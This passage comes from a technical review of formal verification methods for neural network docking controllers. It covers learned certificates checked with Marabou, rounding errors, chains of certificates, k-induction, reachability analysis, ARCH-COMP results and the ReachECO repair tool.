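The one unfiltered success took 181 minutes and 8 rounds. The filtered runs for ±1 m took 25 to 150 minutes and 2 to 10 rounds. The five runs for ±2 m took 70 to 167 minutes. Each of these five runs used 11 to 25 hours of processor time, more than the elapsed time because the work ran on several processor cores at once.

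Five runs per area is a small sample, but the difference at ±2 m is too large to attribute to chance. If the filter had no effect, the probability that all five successes in the ten runs would be filtered runs is 1 in 252. The evidence at ±3 m is weak, since the two successes would both be filtered runs about 22% of the time by chance.

The comparison isolates the filter's effect reasonably well. The unfiltered method follows the conditions of Edwards and colleagues, who provide software for it called Fossil 2.0. Mandal and colleagues wrote their own version instead, so that both methods used the same verifier and task definition. They also used the same α, β and ε for both, values they had found to work well in experiments. If they did most of that tuning on filtered certificates, the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the unfiltered ones, for which the gap between α and β matters more.

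Every successful run finished in about three hours or less, and every failed run was still going after 12 hours. A run that hasn't succeeded after four or five hours therefore seems unlikely to, and restarting with new random weights is probably a better use of the time. If the true success rate at ±3 m is 40%, five parallel runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one verified controller. All five attempts at ±4 m failed.

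A failed run does not show that the policy was unsafe. However, the largest area that a single certificate covered was a square with 6 m sides, only 9% of the area from which Mandal and colleagues had simulated flights of the reward-trained policies.

### What the proof covers

The proof applies to the policy that comes out of the loop. It does not show that the original policy, which reinforcement learning produced, was safe or always docked. That original policy was the starting point for the loop, and it already flew towards the chief.

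The two losses contain no reward, so once the loop begins, nothing trains the policy to save fuel or dock quickly. A policy could double its fuel use without increasing either loss, provided that V still fell at every step. Mandal and colleagues did not report fuel use, reward or average docking time for the verified policies, or measure how much the loop had changed them. The verified policies may be nearly as good as the original reward-trained ones or much worse. A few thousand simulated flights would be enough to compare them and would take little compute.

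The published results do not include two experiments that would show how much each part of the method contributes. The first would keep the policy fixed and train only the certificate, which would either prove something about the original policy or show that the changes to it were necessary. The second would start the loop from a policy with random weights to test whether reinforcement learning was needed.

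The proof also depends on the dynamics that Mandal and colleagues gave the verifier. The next-state formulas in their paper contain mistakes. One thrust term in the position formula is missing its factor of time, so a deputy at full thrust would move 162 m in a step of zero seconds. This is probably a misprint, since the equations of motion printed beside it are correct. The proof applies to the version in their published code, so anyone relying on the result should check the formulas there.

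### The guaranteed docking time

The certificate also guarantees that the deputy will dock within (β − min V)/ε steps, the bound derived earlier. If V ranges from 0 to 1 outside the goal, ε = 10⁻⁷ gives a limit of 10 million steps, or about 116 days at one step per second.

In simulation, most of the reward-trained policies docked in 50 to 60 steps on average, from starting areas larger than any in these proofs. The guaranteed limit is nearly 200,000 times as long. The formula in Mandal and colleagues' proof gives an even longer limit of at least 110 million steps, or about three and a half years, because it uses the minimum of V over all states, and the filter sets V to −10 in the goal. The shorter limit is fairer, since V is −10 only after the deputy has arrived.

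The exact limit depends on the minimum of V outside the goal, which Mandal and colleagues do not report. Their companion paper describes a way to find a certificate's minimum. Marabou searches for a point where V is lower than some starting value, then repeats the search with each lower value it finds until it finds none.

The verified policies may still be fast. Training aimed for a decrease of 10⁻⁴ at each sampled state, and V may fall much faster than that along most of a flight. If the verifier had confirmed a decrease of 10⁻⁴ everywhere, the limit would be 10,000 steps, or under three hours. A guarantee close to the simulated times would require V to fall by about 0.02 per step, but the losses do not encourage this because they are already zero at 10⁻⁴. The method proves that the deputy will dock eventually, which is the liveness property Mandal and colleagues were after. An operator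 who needs docking within ten minutes would have to build that requirement into the training.

### Whether the margins exceed the rounding errors

The required decrease is also small compared with the numerical errors of the checking software. Marabou used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to solve parts of each query. Both programs use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits. By default, Gurobi accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, which is ten times ε. The settings that Mandal and colleagues list for other proofs on the same task do not include a stricter tolerance.

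By itself, this tolerance causes only the harmless false alarms described earlier, in which the solver returns a state that breaks no condition. Gurobi must also rule out these near misses before it can report that no counterexample exists. *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* (2026), which uses Gurobi to check a property of integer programs, describes the same problem in an unrelated field. As the paper's own ε shrank, the tolerance more easily led to false solutions, so the paper uses a relatively large ε.

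The more serious risk is that rounding leads the software to discard a region that contains a real counterexample. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025), which shares several authors with the work on the docking certificates, measured how often such problems arise. The tool, also called PICID, builds on Marabou and writes out a proof each time it finds no counterexample. A separate program checks every step in exact arithmetic. More than 99% of the proofs were valid.

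Most of the exceptions came from one set of 20 queries about safety certificates for controllers. The networks in that set had 64 to 198 neurons, and the network in the docking query has 160. Marabou produced seven proofs for the set. Five were complete, and two had gaps at steps where it had detected numerical trouble. PICID's basic version produced eight proofs. Five were complete, one had a gap and two were invalid. PICID also reported once that no counterexample existed when Marabou had found one.

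Isac and colleagues identified no false answers from Marabou in this test, and a gap in a proof does not make the answer wrong. But certificate queries appear to be unusually sensitive to rounding, and Mandal and colleagues relied on Marabou's answers without a separately checked proof. Such a check would need exact arithmetic to be conclusive. Marabou's built-in proof checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Researchers have built an exact checker in another language, Imandra, but it is slower.

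If rounding hid a small failure of the decrease condition, it would threaten the proof of docking before the proof of safety. Suppose V stayed constant at some state instead of falling by 10⁻⁷. The deputy could then hover there and never dock. It would still be safe, because V would remain at or below β, and the verifier checks separately that no step from such a state leads to an unsafe one. Safety would be at risk only if V could rise over repeated steps until it passed β.

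The annual competition for neural network verifiers has a rule for cases this close, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Under the current rule, a counterexample counts in full only if the network's output violates the property with zero tolerance when a reference program runs the network. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. That allowance is a thousand times the decrease in the docking certificates. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for inputs extremely close to the boundary, the verdict can depend on numerical details of how the program runs the network. Fixing the software version makes the verdict repeatable, but another version might give a different one.

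Even a perfect verifier would leave a second source of error, because it would prove a property of the network in exact arithmetic, while the spacecraft's computer rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the difference can be large. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such effects to detect which computer they are running on and change their behaviour. These networks misled every verifier the team tested.

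That attack requires someone to tamper with the network, which is not the main concern for a docking controller. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, compared tampered and ordinary image classifiers, using a program that certifies that no small change to an image alters its classification. For ordinary networks in single precision, Murray found false certificates only for changes of between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the sizes that matter in practice, from 0.14 to 0.3, found none. When Murray tampered with one network by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic, 24 of its 9,549 certified images had false certificates at the practical size.

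Rounding therefore does little harm to an ordinary network whose certificate has a wide margin, but a margin of 10⁻⁷ is narrow. Rounding in the certificate network does not affect the flight, because only the policy runs on the spacecraft. Rounding in the policy changes the thrust slightly. Suppose the error is 10⁻⁶ newtons, which is plausible for a small network in single precision. After one second, the deputy's velocity differs by about 8 × 10⁻⁸ m/s. This is enough to cancel a decrease of 10⁻⁷ wherever V changes by more than 1.2 for each metre per second of velocity. That is a gentle slope, at which V would differ by only about 0.25 between a deputy at rest and one at the speed limit.

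Running the policy in double precision would make this error several hundred million times smaller. Another option is to verify the program that runs on the spacecraft instead of an idealised network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines tools for this and reports that they do not scale well to large networks. The docking policy has only 40 hidden neurons, so it may be small enough for them to verify.

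A larger ε would help with most of these problems. Mandal and colleagues could recheck their finished networks in Marabou with ε = 10⁻⁵. They trained for ten times that decrease, so many of the certificates might pass unchanged, and any that failed could go back into the training loop. The margin would then be ten times Gurobi's default tolerance and well above the likely rounding error in the policy. The guaranteed docking time would also fall a hundredfold, from 116 days to about 28 hours.

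## Several certificates joined to cover a larger starting area

A single certificate for the docking controller covered starting areas up to ±3 m, but every attempt at ±4 m and ±5 m failed. The task grew while the networks stayed the same size, so one small policy and one small certificate had to handle both the approach and the last metre, and a correction in one place could break a condition in another. The verifier also had more to search, because going from ±3 m to ±5 m raises the area of permitted positions from 64 to 144 square metres.

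Mandal and colleagues overcame this limit with a compositional certificate, a chain of small policies that each have their own certificate. The first policy docks from a small area. The second starts farther out and only has to bring the deputy into the region where the first certificate is at most β, because the first policy is certain to dock from there. A third policy can bring the deputy into the region the second one covers, and so on.

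Only the first policy has to handle the last metre of the approach, which is probably the hardest part. In a separate proof attempt on the same task, Mandal and colleagues found that states near the dock took much longer to verify than distant ones.

Each later policy steers the deputy to the region where the previous certificate V is at most β, rather than to the previous starting area. The starting areas contain only states at rest, so a policy that steered to one would have to stop the deputy there. The region V ≤ β also includes the moving states that the deputy passes through on its way in, so the next policy can take over without a stop.

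### The conditions and the proof

Stage numbers run from 0, nearest the dock, to n − 1. Stage i has a policy πᵢ, a certificate Vᵢ with its own thresholds, an initial set Iᵢ, a goal set Gᵢ and an unsafe set Uᵢ. Each certificate must satisfy the three conditions for its own stage, and the sets must fit together as follows.

- Initial sets: each Iᵢ contains Iᵢ₋₁, and the last one is the full starting area.
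- Goal sets: G₀ is the docking region. Every later Gᵢ consists of the docking region and all states outside Uᵢ₋₁ with Vᵢ₋₁(x) ≤ βᵢ₋₁.
- Unsafe sets: each Uᵢ lies inside Uᵢ₋₁, and the last one is the unsafe set of the full task.

The unsafe sets can shrink from inner to outer stages because an inner stage's unsafe set may include harmless states. In the ±3 m stage, any position more than 4 m away along either axis counts as unsafe. In the ±11 m stage, that limit is 12 m. The speed limit is the same in every stage.

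A small supervising program, which Mandal and colleagues call a meta-controller, chooses the policy. It finds the lowest-numbered stage whose initial set contains the starting state and runs that stage's policy until the deputy enters the stage's goal set. It then switches to the next policy inwards, and so on until the deputy docks. The stage number only goes down, so the meta-controller cannot keep switching back and forth between two policies.

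To prove that the whole flight is safe and ends in docking, suppose πᵢ is in control and Vᵢ is at most βᵢ. The proof for a single certificate shows that the deputy reaches Gᵢ in a finite number of steps without entering Uᵢ. Since Uᵢ contains every state that is unsafe in the full task, this part of the flight is safe. When the deputy reaches Gᵢ, either it has docked or Vᵢ₋₁ is at most βᵢ₋₁. In the second case, the same argument applies to πᵢ₋₁. After at most n − 1 switches, π₀ is in control and docks the deputy. The time limit for the whole flight is the sum of the limits for its stages.

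Adding stages does not weaken this guarantee, because each stage is certain to succeed. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) joins neural policies with separate certificates in a similar way for systems with random dynamics. Each certificate guarantees success only with some probability, so adding stages weakens the overall guarantee. If five stages in a row each succeed at least 99% of the time, the guarantee for the whole chain is only about 95%.

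Certificates can sometimes be chained without training a separate policy for each one. *Sequentially learning regions of attraction from data* (2025) uses nested Lyapunov functions for a single system whose dynamics are unknown. Each function need not decrease in a region around the target, as long as the next function covers that region. Several small certificates might cover one docking policy in the same way, but Mandal and colleagues trained a new policy for each stage.

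### One flight through five stages

Suppose the chain has stages for ±3, ±5, ±7, ±9 and ±11 m. The deputy starts at rest, 10.5 m from the chief along the x axis and 4 m along the y axis. This position is outside ±9 m, so the supervising program selects the ±11 m policy. After each one-second step, the program evaluates the ±9 m certificate at the deputy's new state.

The ±9 m stage treats positions beyond 10 m as unsafe, so the program cannot switch to it until the deputy is within 10 m. The program switches at the first step on which the ±9 m certificate is at most 1, which might be at 9.8 m or 8.5 m, depending on the deputy's velocity. The ±7 m policy takes over somewhere inside 8 m, the ±5 m policy inside 6 m, and the ±3 m policy inside 4 m and then docks. A deputy that starts 4 m away uses only the last two policies.

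With a single certificate, only the policy has to run on the spacecraft. A chain also needs every certificate except the outermost on board, because their values determine when to switch. This adds very little computation, since one policy and one certificate together take about 1,600 multiplications per second.

However, rounding in the certificate can now affect the flight. If it makes the computed value slightly too low, the program may switch just before the deputy enters the region that the next certificate covers. Engineers could prevent this by training each policy to reach a slightly smaller region, such as V ≤ 0.999, and switching at 0.9995. This leaves a margin of 0.0005 on either side, which is much larger than the likely rounding error. Errors in the measured position and velocity might require a wider margin.

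### How far the chain reached

Mandal and colleagues built these chains from filtered certificates, using the same training loop as before. They ran each stage five times, kept the policy and certificate from the fastest successful run, and built the next stage on them. In the table, the fastest total is the sum of the fastest run times from all stages. The average total is the average time for the last stage plus the fastest times for the earlier stages.

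| Starting area | Earlier stages | Successful runs of last stage | Average rounds in last stage | Fastest total | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 m | none | 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 61 minutes | 111 minutes |
| ±5 m | ±3 | 5 of 5 | 4.4 | 109 minutes | 179 minutes |
| ±7 m | ±3, ±5 | 5 of 5 | 2.8 | 153 minutes | 170 minutes |
| ±9 m | ±3, ±5, ±7 | 5 of 5 | 3.4 | 215 minutes | 267 minutes |
| ±11 m | ±3, ±5, ±7, ±9 | 5 of 5 | 2.6 | 344 minutes | 464 minutes |

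The largest chain covered ±11 m, more than 13 times the area of the best single certificate. Across all their chains, Mandal and colleagues succeeded in all 80 attempts at stages after the first. This is strong evidence that chaining makes each training problem easier, since a single certificate failed in all ten attempts at ±4 m and ±5 m.

The five-stage chain took 20,641 seconds (5.7 hours), which is realistic for a team that can run five attempts in parallel and stop when the first one succeeds. A team that can run only one attempt at a time would need about 29 hours on average. The average times of successful runs add up to about 11 hours across the five stages. The ±3 m stage succeeded in only 40% of its runs, and each failure used the full 12 hours, so an average of 1.5 failures before the first success adds another 18 hours.

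Mandal and colleagues also trained ten two-stage chains from ±2 m to ±4 m without keeping only the fastest first stage, which gives a better idea of ordinary running times. All ten succeeded, taking 3.4 to 7.5 hours and averaging 4.9. The fastest route between the same two areas took 2.5 hours. Much of the spread came from luck in training the second stage. Two runs from the same ±2 m certificate took 96 and 345 minutes.

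### Choosing the stages

The method has no general rule for how far each stage should extend, which Mandal and colleagues leave to future work. Their results slightly favour longer steps. Going from ±3 m to ±5 m in one step took 109 minutes in total at best, compared with 120 minutes with an intermediate stage at ±4 m. The chain with 2 m steps reached ±7 m in 153 minutes, while a chain with 1 m steps had used 161 minutes before its ±7 m stage began.

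Shorter steps did not reliably make training times more predictable. The slowest run that went to ±5 m in one step took 322 minutes, while the slowest that went through ±4 m first took 199 minutes. But the 1 m step from ±5 m to ±6 m took anywhere from 42 minutes to almost 7 hours.

The size of the first stage matters more. Chains that began at ±3 m reached ±4 m in 97 minutes at best, compared with 149 minutes for those that began at ±2 m. But the ±2 m stage succeeded in all five runs, so it is the safer choice for a team that cannot run several attempts in parallel.

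Later stages also need more careful sampling. When a chain grows from ±9 m to ±11 m, the old starting area makes up 67% of the new one. If the training data contain too few states from the outer ring, the new certificate's values there can exceed β, leaving uncovered the states it was meant to add. Mandal and colleagues therefore sample the ring deliberately, along with points close to each sampled state.

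As a compromise, a state counts as an intermediate goal only if the immediately preceding certificate covers it or the deputy has docked. States covered only by earlier certificates do not count, although a policy that can dock from them already exists. Including them would reduce what must be proved at each new stage.

Joining certificates makes the verification problem larger. To check whether a step begins or ends in the goal, the verifier needs up to two copies of the preceding certificate, which raises the number of neurons in the check from 160 to 280. With the fuller definition, the ±11 m stage would need two copies of all four earlier certificates, bringing the total to 640 neurons. Mandal and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation. They probably lost little by leaving those states out, because a deputy flying inwards will usually enter the preceding certificate's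 region first.

Separate stages can also make a controller easier to repair. When the dynamics change in part of the state space, *VeRecycle* (2025) identifies which guarantees still hold for each policy in a sequence, so that engineers can reuse the least affected policies. In the docking chain, a change near the chief might affect only the first stage. But a retrained first certificate would cover a slightly different region, which would give the second stage a new goal, and engineers would have to verify that stage again.

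### Distance, dimensions and network size

The benchmark's original policy trained from 150 m away. A circle with that radius covers about 70,700 square metres, and the ±11 m square covers 0.7% of it. Continuing the chain to ±150 m in 2 m steps would require another 70 stages. If each stage took 129 minutes, the fastest time for the ±11 m stage, all 70 would take more than six days.

The true figure could be higher because each new ring is larger than the last, growing from about 250 square metres for the ±11 m stage to about 3,600 for a ±150 m stage. It could also be lower, since a policy far from the target has little to do except fly inwards, so longer steps might work. The fastest runs for the last four stages took 48, 44, 63 and 129 minutes. Four times are too few to predict the next 70, although the doubling at the end suggests that later stages may take longer. Kresse and colleagues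 have since certified docking from much farther away than 11 m, using reachability analysis instead of certificates.

A chain helps much less with extra state variables, because it divides the task by distance and each stage still has to cover every direction and velocity. Docking in three dimensions has six state variables instead of four. Cutting each variable's range into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes with four variables and a million with six. Verifiers cut more selectively, but the number of boxes still tends to grow quickly. Kresse and colleagues' method has the same difficulty, and they describe higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge.

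Network size is less of a problem if the task divides into simple parts. The five policies have 200 hidden neurons in total, but no check includes more than one policy. This advantage disappears if a single stage needs a large network. The benchmark's original policy had 512 hidden neurons, and nobody has shown that this kind of certificate works at that size. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural network controllers, tests docking with a policy that has two layers of 256 neurons and starts 70 to 106 m from the chief along each axis. But the test covers only the speed limit over 40 steps, which is too short to reach the chief.

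### Certificates for several vehicles

Some tasks have many state variables because they involve many vehicles. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) divides these tasks by vehicle instead of by distance. One certificate for 30 vehicles with two state variables each would have 60 inputs. Zhou and colleagues instead use a separate Lyapunov function for each vehicle, which depends on that vehicle's state, and a separate barrier function, which also depends on nearby vehicles.

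The vehicles affect one another, so it would be too strict to require every Lyapunov function to fall all the time. A car may have to leave its ideal spacing for a moment because the car in front brakes. The condition for vehicle i is therefore

rate of change of Vᵢ ≤ λᵢ₁V₁ + λᵢ₂V₂ + …

where the sum includes only the vehicle itself and its current neighbours. The coefficients for other vehicles cannot be negative. The coefficients as a whole must also be such that, if every Vᵢ changed as fast as the condition allows, all of them would shrink to zero.

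For example, two vehicles might each have a coefficient of −1 for itself and 0.5 for the other. If V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 4, the condition allows V₁ to rise at a rate of up to 1, because −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. But V₂ must fall at a rate of at least 3.5, so the total falls at a rate of at least 2.5. The total always falls at a rate of at least half its current value, so both vehicles settle at their goals. The general proof uses a weighted total of all the functions. It also shows that the vehicles stay at their goals after they arrive, which the docking certificates do not show.

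The barrier functions work similarly, with positive values for safe states. A vehicle's barrier value can fall, but the condition keeps it from falling below zero as long as the other vehicles are safe, so all the vehicles stay safe if they all start safe.

Zhou and colleagues train the policies, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions together and use Marabou to find counterexamples. They verify against neural networks that approximate the dynamics, and add a margin to each condition to allow for approximation error and discrete time steps. This addresses a weakness of the docking proof, which assumes that its model is correct. But they measure the approximation error only on a grid of sample states, and the proof assumes that the measured limit holds everywhere. A complete proof would also have to bound the error between grid points.

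The method was tested in simulation on ground vehicles, not on aircraft or spacecraft. In one test, a leading robot and three followers kept a formation while travelling 20 m past three obstacles. The robots stayed farther from the obstacles with a graph neural network, which explicitly represents the relations between robots and obstacles. Their closest distance to an obstacle averaged 0.27 m across runs, compared with 0.11 m with an ordinary network.

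The other test was a platoon of three automated cars behind a lead car. The average time to collision was 27.9 seconds with the cooperative certificates, 27.4 seconds with the original reinforcement learning policy, and 24.0 seconds with a policy trained using certificates that ignored the interaction between cars. The cooperative policy's error in following the desired speed was 12% larger than the original policy's. The certificates therefore changed average performance only slightly, and their main benefit is the guarantee.

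Training and verification took about 37 minutes for three cars and two hours for six, but did not finish within the time limit for 30 or 300. Zhou and colleagues then reused the policies and certificates from the three-car platoon in the larger platoons, with no further training or verification.

Their theorem as written does not justify this reuse, because it requires each car in the new platoon to correspond to a different car in the original one, so the new platoon cannot be larger. The restriction matters because a condition that holds for a short platoon can fail for a long one. Suppose each car has a coefficient of −1 for itself and 0.6 for the cars directly ahead and behind. With three cars, the Lyapunov functions must shrink to zero. With five, the same coefficients allow them to grow. This does not happen if each car's condition involves only itself and the cars ahead, because disturbances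 then pass in one direction and cannot build up between neighbours. A proof for that case might support the reuse, but Zhou and colleagues would have to show that their certificates have this one-way form.

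## Other attempts to prove the docking controller safe

While developing certificates, Mandal and colleagues tried several other methods on the docking controller. K-induction proved a property weaker than safe docking, and three kinds of reachability analysis produced no proof. In 2026, Kresse and colleagues made reachability analysis work from much farther away, but for a controller built from lookup tables instead of an ordinary neural network.

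### Proving progress over several steps

A certificate's value has to fall on every step, but the distance to the chief does not always do so. A deputy moving away at 0.2 m/s needs at least 2.4 seconds of full thrust to stop, and its distance rises until then. k-induction allows such delays because it only requires a measure of progress to be lower after k steps. The verifier connects k copies of the policy and dynamics, as in bounded model checking, but starts from an arbitrary state instead of an initial one. The result therefore applies again every k steps, so a check of k steps can cover a flight of any length.

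Mandal and colleagues used the Manhattan distance as their measure and added an alternative for a deputy that is still slowing down. If (x, y, vx, vy) is the state now and (x′, y′, vx′, vy′) is the state k steps later, at least one of these must hold for some fixed ε > 0:

- The distance has fallen: |x′| + |y′| < |x| + |y| − ε.
- The speed measure has fallen: |vx′| + |vy′| < |vx| + |vy| − ε.

If this is true of every state, the deputy must at some point move closer to the chief. If it never did, the speed measure would have to fall by more than ε again and again. Starting from 0.4 m/s with ε = 0.01, it would be below zero after 40 falls, which is impossible for a sum of absolute values.

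The proof attempt covered positions up to 25 m from the chief and velocities up to 0.2 m/s, both measured along each axis. Mandal and colleagues split the positions into 25 regions. For each region, a program tried values of k in order from 1 up to 20, with a limit of about 1.4 hours per value. When the program ran out of time on a region, they split that region further. They proved the property in all 71 resulting regions, with values of k from 1 to 12, a mean of 5 and a median of 3.

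Half of the regions took less than two seconds each, while the slowest took 72 minutes. The mean was 194 seconds, or 3.8 hours for all 71, not counting any earlier attempts that timed out. The regions near the chief were the hardest. At k = 12 the verifier must handle 12 copies of the policy, or 480 hidden neurons, compared with 160 for a single certificate.

The area is more than five times as large as the one covered by the longest chain of certificates, and the policy had trained on flights that began only 5 m from the chief. But the proof establishes much less. It does not cover the speed limit, and moving closer at some point does not guarantee docking. For example, a deputy could swing like a pendulum along a line 2 m to one side of the chief. Its speed would fall on the way out and its distance would fall on the way in, so with a suitable k for each part of the swing it would satisfy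 the property forever without docking.

Mandal and colleagues recognised that a proof of docking needs more. They proposed, but left to future work, showing that whenever a step brings the deputy closer, it is closer by at least ε by some later step. As written, this condition would still not exclude the pendulum, because each of the pendulum's inward steps already brings it closer by a definite amount. A complete proof would also have to limit how far the deputy can drift back out.

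The argument also needs the property to hold at every state the deputy visits, but the proof does not cover all of them. A deputy 24.9 m away that is moving outwards at 0.2 m/s leaves the proved area within a second. The speed limit also permits velocities that the proof leaves out, such as 0.21 m/s along one axis at a distance of 10 m. The property cannot hold for a deputy at rest at the chief, because neither its distance nor its speed can decrease further, so the result can apply only outside some region around the dock.

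Before settling on the Manhattan distance, Mandal and colleagues tried describing the deputy's position by its true distance r and an angle. The property then only requires that either r or its rate of change fall. They trained a policy with these inputs but found no published closed-form solution for the motion in these coordinates. Converting the existing equations gave highly nonlinear dynamics, and a tool that replaces curves with straight-line bounds returned results too complex to verify.

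### Why tubes and grids failed

A forward tube is a sequence of sets in which the first contains the starting states and each later set contains every state the deputy can reach in k steps from the previous set. If one of these sets lies entirely inside the docking region, every flight docks. The computed sets have to be simple enough to describe, so they include some states that no flight visits, and the next set has to include everything reachable from those states too. Mandal and colleagues could not find a sequence that ended inside the docking region.

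A backward tube starts with the docking region and looks for a set of states that all lead into it k steps later. It then looks for a set that leads into that one, and so on until the sets cover the starting area. The difficulty was finding earlier sets that were large enough. Two deputies that start at the same point with velocities differing by 0.2 m/s are a metre apart after five seconds unless the policy corrects the difference, and the docking square is only 0.7 m across. They also have to be inside the square at the same moment, and a deputy flying at 0.2 m/s crosses it in 3.5 seconds.

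The chain of certificates grows outwards from the dock in a similar way. It succeeds partly because training adjusts both the policy and the shape of each region, and partly because the deputies may arrive at different times.

In the third approach, Mandal and colleagues considered positions within 10 m of the chief and velocities up to 1.6 m/s along each axis, and divided these states into a grid of cells. They drew an arrow from one cell to another if at least one state in the first leads to the second in one step. If no path of arrows leaves the grid or revisits a cell, every flight must eventually reach the dock.

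If a deputy stays in one cell for two steps, that cell gets an arrow to itself, which counts as a cycle. They therefore made most cells so that at least one velocity component keeps the same sign throughout the cell. A deputy in such a cell always drifts in one direction and eventually leaves, so they could ignore the arrow. Where a cell had to include zero velocity, they made its velocity range narrow enough that the deputy would leave after one step.

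The longer paths were the main problem, because some of them are paths that no deputy can fly. The graph has an arrow from one cell to another if at least one state in the first cell leads to the second, and the next arrow can start from a different state in the second cell than the one just reached. One published example starts almost at rest, about 4 to 5.5 m from the chief along each axis, and moves inwards for three cells. Between the third cell and the fourth, the velocity along the y axis changes from inward to outward. The path then goes from within 2.4 m of the chief along that axis to beyond 7 m in four one-second steps, and on to the edge of the grid. The speed along the axis never exceeds 0.09 m/s in those cells, so a real deputy would need at least 53 seconds to cover the distance, and the policy would be correcting its course throughout.

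The path is so fast because it enters each cell at the near edge and leaves from the far edge one step later, without having to travel the distance between them. False cycles arise in the same way. If one state in a cell leads outwards and some state in the neighbouring cell leads back, the two transitions form a loop, even though no single flight follows both. Mandal and colleagues divided the cells further, but they kept finding longer and longer cycles, and every cell had a path out of the grid. They abandoned the grid and used certificates instead. A certificate avoids false paths because the decrease condition compares each state with its own successor and never joins the movements of different deputies.

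### The competition problem

Other teams have attempted the docking task through ARCH-COMP, an annual competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. The competition compares what the tools can do but does not rank them. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the results for systems with neural network controllers, which involved five tools and 12 problems.

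The docking problem uses a tanh policy the same size as the benchmark's original. Along each axis, the deputy starts 70 to 106 m from the chief with a velocity of up to 0.28 m/s in either direction. The tools must prove that the deputy obeys the speed limit for 40 seconds, but not that it docks.

No tool in the report proved the controller safe for the full starting region. The reachability tool CORA ran for 100 seconds and returned "unknown". Its simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew too large to prove safety. NNV was also inconclusive because its estimates were too conservative. JuliaReach returned "unknown" for the full region but proved safety for starting velocities within 0.14 m/s. The other two tools, CROWN-Reach and immrax, have no docking result in the report.

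A year later, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) listed four tools, since NNV did not take part. CORA again returned "unknown", after 95 seconds, and JuliaReach again succeeded only with the smaller range of velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is the only nonlinear safety rule among the competition's problems.

The rule is probably only part of the explanation. CORA's set had already grown too large to be useful under any realistic limit, and JuliaReach could handle the same rule when the deputy started more slowly. The starting region also leaves almost no room for error. At its nearest corner, 99 m from the chief, the limit is 0.403 m/s, and a deputy moving at 0.28 m/s along both axes has a speed of 0.396 m/s. About a tenth of a second of full thrust in the wrong direction uses up the difference, so even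 a small overestimate of the deputy's speed makes the proof fail. With velocities capped at 0.14 m/s, the margin at that corner is about 0.2 m/s, nearly 30 times as large.

### Repairing the controller where the proof fails

A failed reachability proof usually gives an engineer little help in fixing the controller. It shows the step at which the set of possible states touches the unsafe region, but the action responsible may have come much earlier, as when a car is already going too fast to brake in time. Retraining might fix that failure but cause others. Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, a program that uses the failed proof to find which actions to change and keeps the rest of the controller the same.

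The lookup-table policies compare each of the four state variables with 161 thresholds, which gives about 690 million cells. The finished policy is a digital circuit, so the verifier can look up the exact thrusts instead of estimating a neural network's output. It only has to calculate the deputy's motion, which is linear.

The program works with boxes, each of which gives a range for every state variable. It repeats the following steps:

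1. It moves each box forward by one second under the thrusts for its cell, enclosing every state the deputy passes through on the way.
2. It cuts the new boxes along the cell boundaries, so that each piece has a single action, and removes any part that has docked safely.
3. If a box touches the unsafe region, it looks for a different action in that cell. If no candidate works, it goes back one step and looks for an earlier change that keeps the deputy safe for two steps, then three, and so on.
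4. It chooses one action for every affected cell so that all the repairs found so far hold together, and tries to stay close to the original policy.
5. It resumes the forward calculation with the changed policy.

The fourth step is necessary because repairing two failures can require different actions in the same cell, but the policy can have only one action per cell. When that happens, the program looks for an earlier repair to one of the failures.

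This method avoids many of the problems that made the earlier tubes and grid fail. A box that enters a cell at one edge stays near that edge, whereas in the grid it could immediately leave from the other side. To save time, the program merges boxes that fall in the same cell, which can create false paths again. When a merged box fails, the program recalculates that part without merging. If the failure disappears, it was false and needs no repair. Because the program removes boxes as they dock, the deputies need not all be inside the docking square at once.

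Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the program certifies is safe under the modelled dynamics. They also prove that the program always stops, though it may return "unknown". The program is guaranteed to find a repair only if one exists among the actions it tries and its estimates of the deputy's motion are tight enough to confirm it. For docking, the candidate actions came from a simple backup controller that steers the deputy towards the chief at 0.15 m/s.

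The starting region, 70 to 120 m from the chief along each axis, has nearly twice the area of the competition's. Kresse and colleagues also proved more than the competition requires, because they continued until every box had reached the same 0.7 m docking square that the certificates use. They obtained these results for their three policies:

| Policy | Safe simulated flights from the region, before repair | Safe simulated flights from a 130 m circle, before repair | Cells changed | Time to verify and repair |
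|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 100% | 95.6% | 0 | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 75.9% | 96.0% | 3,309 | 65 minutes |

The changes to the third policy affect about five cells in every million, mostly near the dock, where k-induction had also been slowest. The policy had failed in almost a quarter of its flights, but with the changes it cannot fail from the certified region. Its average reward also rose slightly, from 3.00 to 3.06. In 21 cases across the experiment, changing the last action before a violation was too late to prevent it, and the program had to go back a further step.

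The patch for the third policy changed its behaviour only slightly but added about 6,400 lookup tables, three times the number in the policy's own two layers. A simpler patch that changed every cell from which one step could break the limit would have added at least 120,000. Most of those changes would be unnecessary because they affect cells that no flight from the starting region visits.

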